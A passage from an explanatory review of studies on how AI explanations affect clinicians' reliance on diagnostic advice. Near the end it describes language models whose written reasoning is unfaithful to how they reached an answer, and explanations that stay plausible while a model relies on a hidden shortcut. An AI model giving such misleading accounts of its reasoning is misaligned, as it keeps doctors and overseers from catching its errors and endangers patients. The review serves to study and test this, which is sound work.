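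The short and step-by-step answers differ in accuracy by one case in 20. If nine in ten radiologists follow correct advice, getting one more case right can add at most about 4.5 points to a group's score. The explanation would then account for some of the 7.2 points, provided the two formats were otherwise right and wrong about the same cases.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. In a statistical model that allowed for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the short-answer group's odds of a right diagnosis. They also looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, and found no significant difference between formats. In those cases, the groups scored 89.6% with short answers, 95.8% with lists and 94.0% with step-by-step text, compared with 77.6% without AI.

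The second check is weak evidence. Judging by the percentages, it may have used only eight cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 must have been right in most or all of them. Cases that GPT-4 got right can't show whether an explanation helps radiologists catch its mistakes. Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers also shrank the step-by-step group's lead over the group without AI, to 4.6 points. That adjustment may be too strict, since step-by-step explanations are naturally longer and take more time to read.

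#### Whether the steps exposed errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the written steps help physicians to identify and correct the AI's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, using the first diagnosis for the lists:

| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
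| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses much more often with step-by-step text than with lists. But they rejected them about as often with short answers as with step-by-step text, so the steps don't seem to have exposed errors that a short answer would have hidden. These two formats differed most clearly in the second row, where readers of step-by-step text followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time even when its explanation was incorrect. This suggests they were judging the diagnosis, or were impressed by the length of the argument, more than they were checking the steps.

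Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the lists may have done harm because five options look complete, so a radiologist who sees five plausible diseases may stop looking for a sixth. The same could happen with any system that shows doctors a debate among a few named diagnoses.

GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists. On these cases, almost anything that made the radiologists agree with it more often, even an empty assurance, would have raised their scores. The same text could lower scores where the AI is weaker than the doctor.

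### Text against heat maps

Kayser and colleagues directly compared text explanations with heat maps and controlled how often the AI's advice was wrong. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heat map, advice with text, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as absent, maybe present or definitely present.

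Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Combining their ratings with the accuracy of the advice gives four cases:

| | Mostly incorrect explanation | Mostly correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | *Revealing*: the flaws in the explanation help the reader notice that the advice is wrong | *Misleading*: accurate details make the wrong advice look sound |
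| **Right advice** | *Confusing*: the flaws make the reader doubt good advice | *Convincing*: accurate details support good advice |

In the misleading example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the air sacs of the lungs, yet its explanation received high marks for accuracy. This is possible because an explanation can correctly describe a shadow and its location but attribute it to the wrong disease. The ratings measure medical accuracy, so they do not show whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its suggestion.

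Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but text explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. They were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice if it came with a mostly correct text than if it had no explanation. When the advice was right but its explanation was poor, participants with text did better than those with the other formats because they accepted the advice anyway.

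The combination of text and heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice (the revealing and convincing cases). In these cases, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone. A reader can compare the two, and if the text mentions fluid at the base of the left lung but the heat map highlights the right shoulder, she has a reason to doubt the advice.

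However, a doctor cannot choose to see only matching explanations. In the misleading and confusing cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, though this drop could be due to chance. Before showing both, a hospital would need to know how often each of the four cases occurs with its own software. Doctors also spent 43 seconds per X-ray with the combination, compared with 36 seconds with the advice alone.

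#### Boxes and example images

The type of visual explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

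The advice was right in three quarters of the cases, so boxes led to about five more correct diagnoses per 100 than example images did. But physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right, and they did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so either format could have been worse than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, so the study tested ideal boxes, whereas a real Grad-CAM map would often highlight the wrong place.

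### Biased models

A heat map that highlights a chest drain or a metal marker should warn clinicians that the model has learned a shortcut. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they heed such a warning.

According to The Hospitalist, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients. They read nine descriptions of people with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models with a deliberate bias. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with image-based explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231).

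Normal predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. The explanations did not prevent this, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has no direct bearing on whether a patient has pneumonia, but a model can use it as a sign of age.

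This result is the strongest evidence here that a faithful explanation will not protect patients by itself. Clinicians followed the advice even though the explanations gave them what they needed to reject it. However, they were not radiologists, who might have recognised the highlighted bone more readily, and they had only nine cases in which to notice a pattern. A safety committee that looks at hundreds of maps from the same model has a much better chance of noticing one. The result therefore supports using heat maps to look for shortcuts before deployment more than using them at the bedside.

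### What the explanation adds to the answer

Several experiments gave clinicians the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards, which separates the two effects. The results are modest.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

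Nicolson and colleagues found much the same in a different task. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, with an average error of 23.5 days. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the error to 15.7 days. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the scan with parts of scans the model had learned from, reduced it to 14.3 days, again not a significant change. Some participants got worse with explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of cases to 98% after seeing them, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The explanations also made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small average benefit, and practice may have helped them by the last stage.

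These results mean that a vendor who reports only that doctors improved with an "explainable AI" has probably shown that the AI's answers were good, rather than that its explanations helped. The results don't prove that explanations are useless.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of language models and raises a similar difficulty with them. In the first, giving doctors GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it improved their decisions about patient care but took more time. In the third, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI's first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone. Each trial tested access to a whole system, so none shows what the system's written reasons contributed.

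#### Doctors and laypeople

A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 isolated the effect of explanatory text. Primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a language model's explanation or images of similar lesions.

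When the AI was wrong, the laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the text. When the AI was right, the text helped them more than the prediction alone. The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the text, their confidence better matched whether they were correct. This may be useful even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test.

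This is consistent with the ratings of forum answers by Afolabi's team, in which laypeople's trust in ChatGPT was almost unrelated to physicians' ratings of its accuracy. It also means that a hospital should not test an explanation only on doctors and then show it to patients.

#### Citations

Many medical chatbots now support their answers with links to guidelines and case reports. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians used such answers. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided, saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

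The clinicians had recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, so Chanda and colleagues could look only at cases in which following the AI would change the clinician's answer. This measures reliance better than counting agreement does, since a doctor who already suspected sepsis hasn't relied on an AI that also predicts it.

| What the physician did | When at least one source seemed to support the AI | When none did |
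|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations were generally a reasonable cue to whether the AI was right. Its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who checked the citations judged that at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when they judged that none did. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

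The study does not show that the citations caused this. The physicians decided which sources were supportive, and a physician already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Nobody saw the answers without citations. A stronger test would use the same wrong answers and randomly attach either a relevant-looking source or none.

### Multi-agent transcripts

No published experiment appears to have measured whether reading a multi-agent discussion makes clinicians' decisions more accurate. The closest is Kuai and colleagues' test of MDTRoom, a screen that organises the agents' discussion into cards and marks where agents disagree, which evidence each one used and when an opinion changed.

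Twelve participants from various specialties each worked on two rare-disease cases, one with MDTRoom and one with the discussion as a single long transcript. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to follow changes of opinion at 6.17 with MDTRoom and 3.75 with the transcript, and their ability to understand conflicts between agents at 5.58 and 3.25. They found MDTRoom less mentally demanding, and all 12 preferred it. Their confidence in their diagnoses was nearly the same with both.

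These ratings are good evidence that long transcripts are hard to use. But Kuai and colleagues did not report the participants' accuracy, so the ratings don't show whether either display led to the right diagnosis. All participants worked with a discussion, so the study also can't show whether the agents helped.

The interviews suggest both a benefit and a risk. Six participants said the marked conflicts drew their attention to unusual findings, such as a bone marrow result, that they might not have recognised as important. But one participant gave the agents her own interpretation of a disputed finding, which strengthened an agent's later reasoning. That reasoning made her more confident, even though it partly repeated her own opinion.

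A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to see the panel's final answer alone, the answer with a summary of the disagreements, or the answer with the full transcript. It would need to include cases in which the agents agree on a wrong diagnosis, since clinicians may find wrong advice hardest to reject when the transcript shows three specialists agreeing.

### How unfaithful text can help, and when it should fail

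The step-by-step text in Spitzer's experiment was probably not a record of how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses. In the published example, the first sentence diagnoses a cancer that has spread from the eye, and the reasons follow. Because a language model writes its text in order, those reasons cannot have produced the diagnosis. In Kayser's experiment, the software that wrote the explanations also received the predicted finding before it began. Models often give the same answers to medical exam questions when researchers damage or remove their reasoning, which also suggests that the written reasoning is often not how they reach their answers.

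Such text can still help because it contains medical claims that the reader can check. For example, a remark about bleeding may prompt the doctor to look at the surgical drain. The benefit should disappear when readers can't judge the claims, as with the laypeople in the skin study, or when the text gives good medical reasons for a wrong answer, as in Kayser's misleading explanations. A language model that has already chosen a diagnosis can usually cite real findings to support it, because most sick patients have some signs that fit several diseases.

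The most dangerous failure occurs when the model relies on a shortcut, because the explanation may still sound sensible after the model stops working. If the sepsis alert relies on the hour of the lactate test, and the surgical ward begins taking lactate samples from every patient at 3 a.m., the software will issue alerts for patients who are recovering normally. A language model explaining these alerts could cite a fast pulse, a mild fever and a recent operation, all of which are true and common after surgery. Doctors who had found such explanations helpful for months could not tell from the new ones that the alerts had become unreliable. A faithful explanation would list "lactate ordered at 03:00" near the top. Jabbour's results suggest that a tired doctor might overlook even that, but the safety committee could spot it in a week's alerts.

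#### A test for the sepsis alert

The hospital can test whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model's calculation to help doctors. For past alerts, it shows doctors one of three screens at random: the alert alone, the alert with the vendor's explanation, or the alert with a paragraph by a language model that has read the patient's notes but has no information about how the alert was calculated. If the second and third screens improve decisions equally, the doctors are probably benefiting from the medical content. The hospital could then show a plain summary of the notes instead of an explanation presented as the model's reasoning.

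A test with clinicians can also include deliberately false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to do this with explanations that score each feature's contribution. The researchers shuffled the scores among the features, so that a large contribution might end up next to an irrelevant measurement, and had experts review the results. They then showed clinicians the AI's recommended insulin dose with the shuffled list, without telling them it was faulty. If doctors follow the advice just as often with a shuffled list as with the correct one, they are not using the scores to judge it. Such a test should use past or invented cases, so that no patient's treatment depends on a false explanation.

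The number of wrong alerts determines how large the experiment must be. Suppose the hospital hopes the explanation will reduce the share of wrong alerts that doctors follow from 50% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 170 decisions on wrong alerts with the explanation and another 170 without it. If a third of the cases contain wrong alerts, 20 doctors in each group would have to review about 26 cases each. The real number is somewhat higher because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Most of the studies in Gambetti's survey had fewer than 25 clinicians, so they were unlikely to detect such an effect even if they had tested for it.

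The share of wrong alerts on most wards is also far from a third. Before deciding, the hospital should put the measured changes in agreement into the formula above, along with the share of alerts that are right on its own ward. An explanation that gains four correct decisions per 100 with one model may lose two with another, even if the doctors respond to it the same way.
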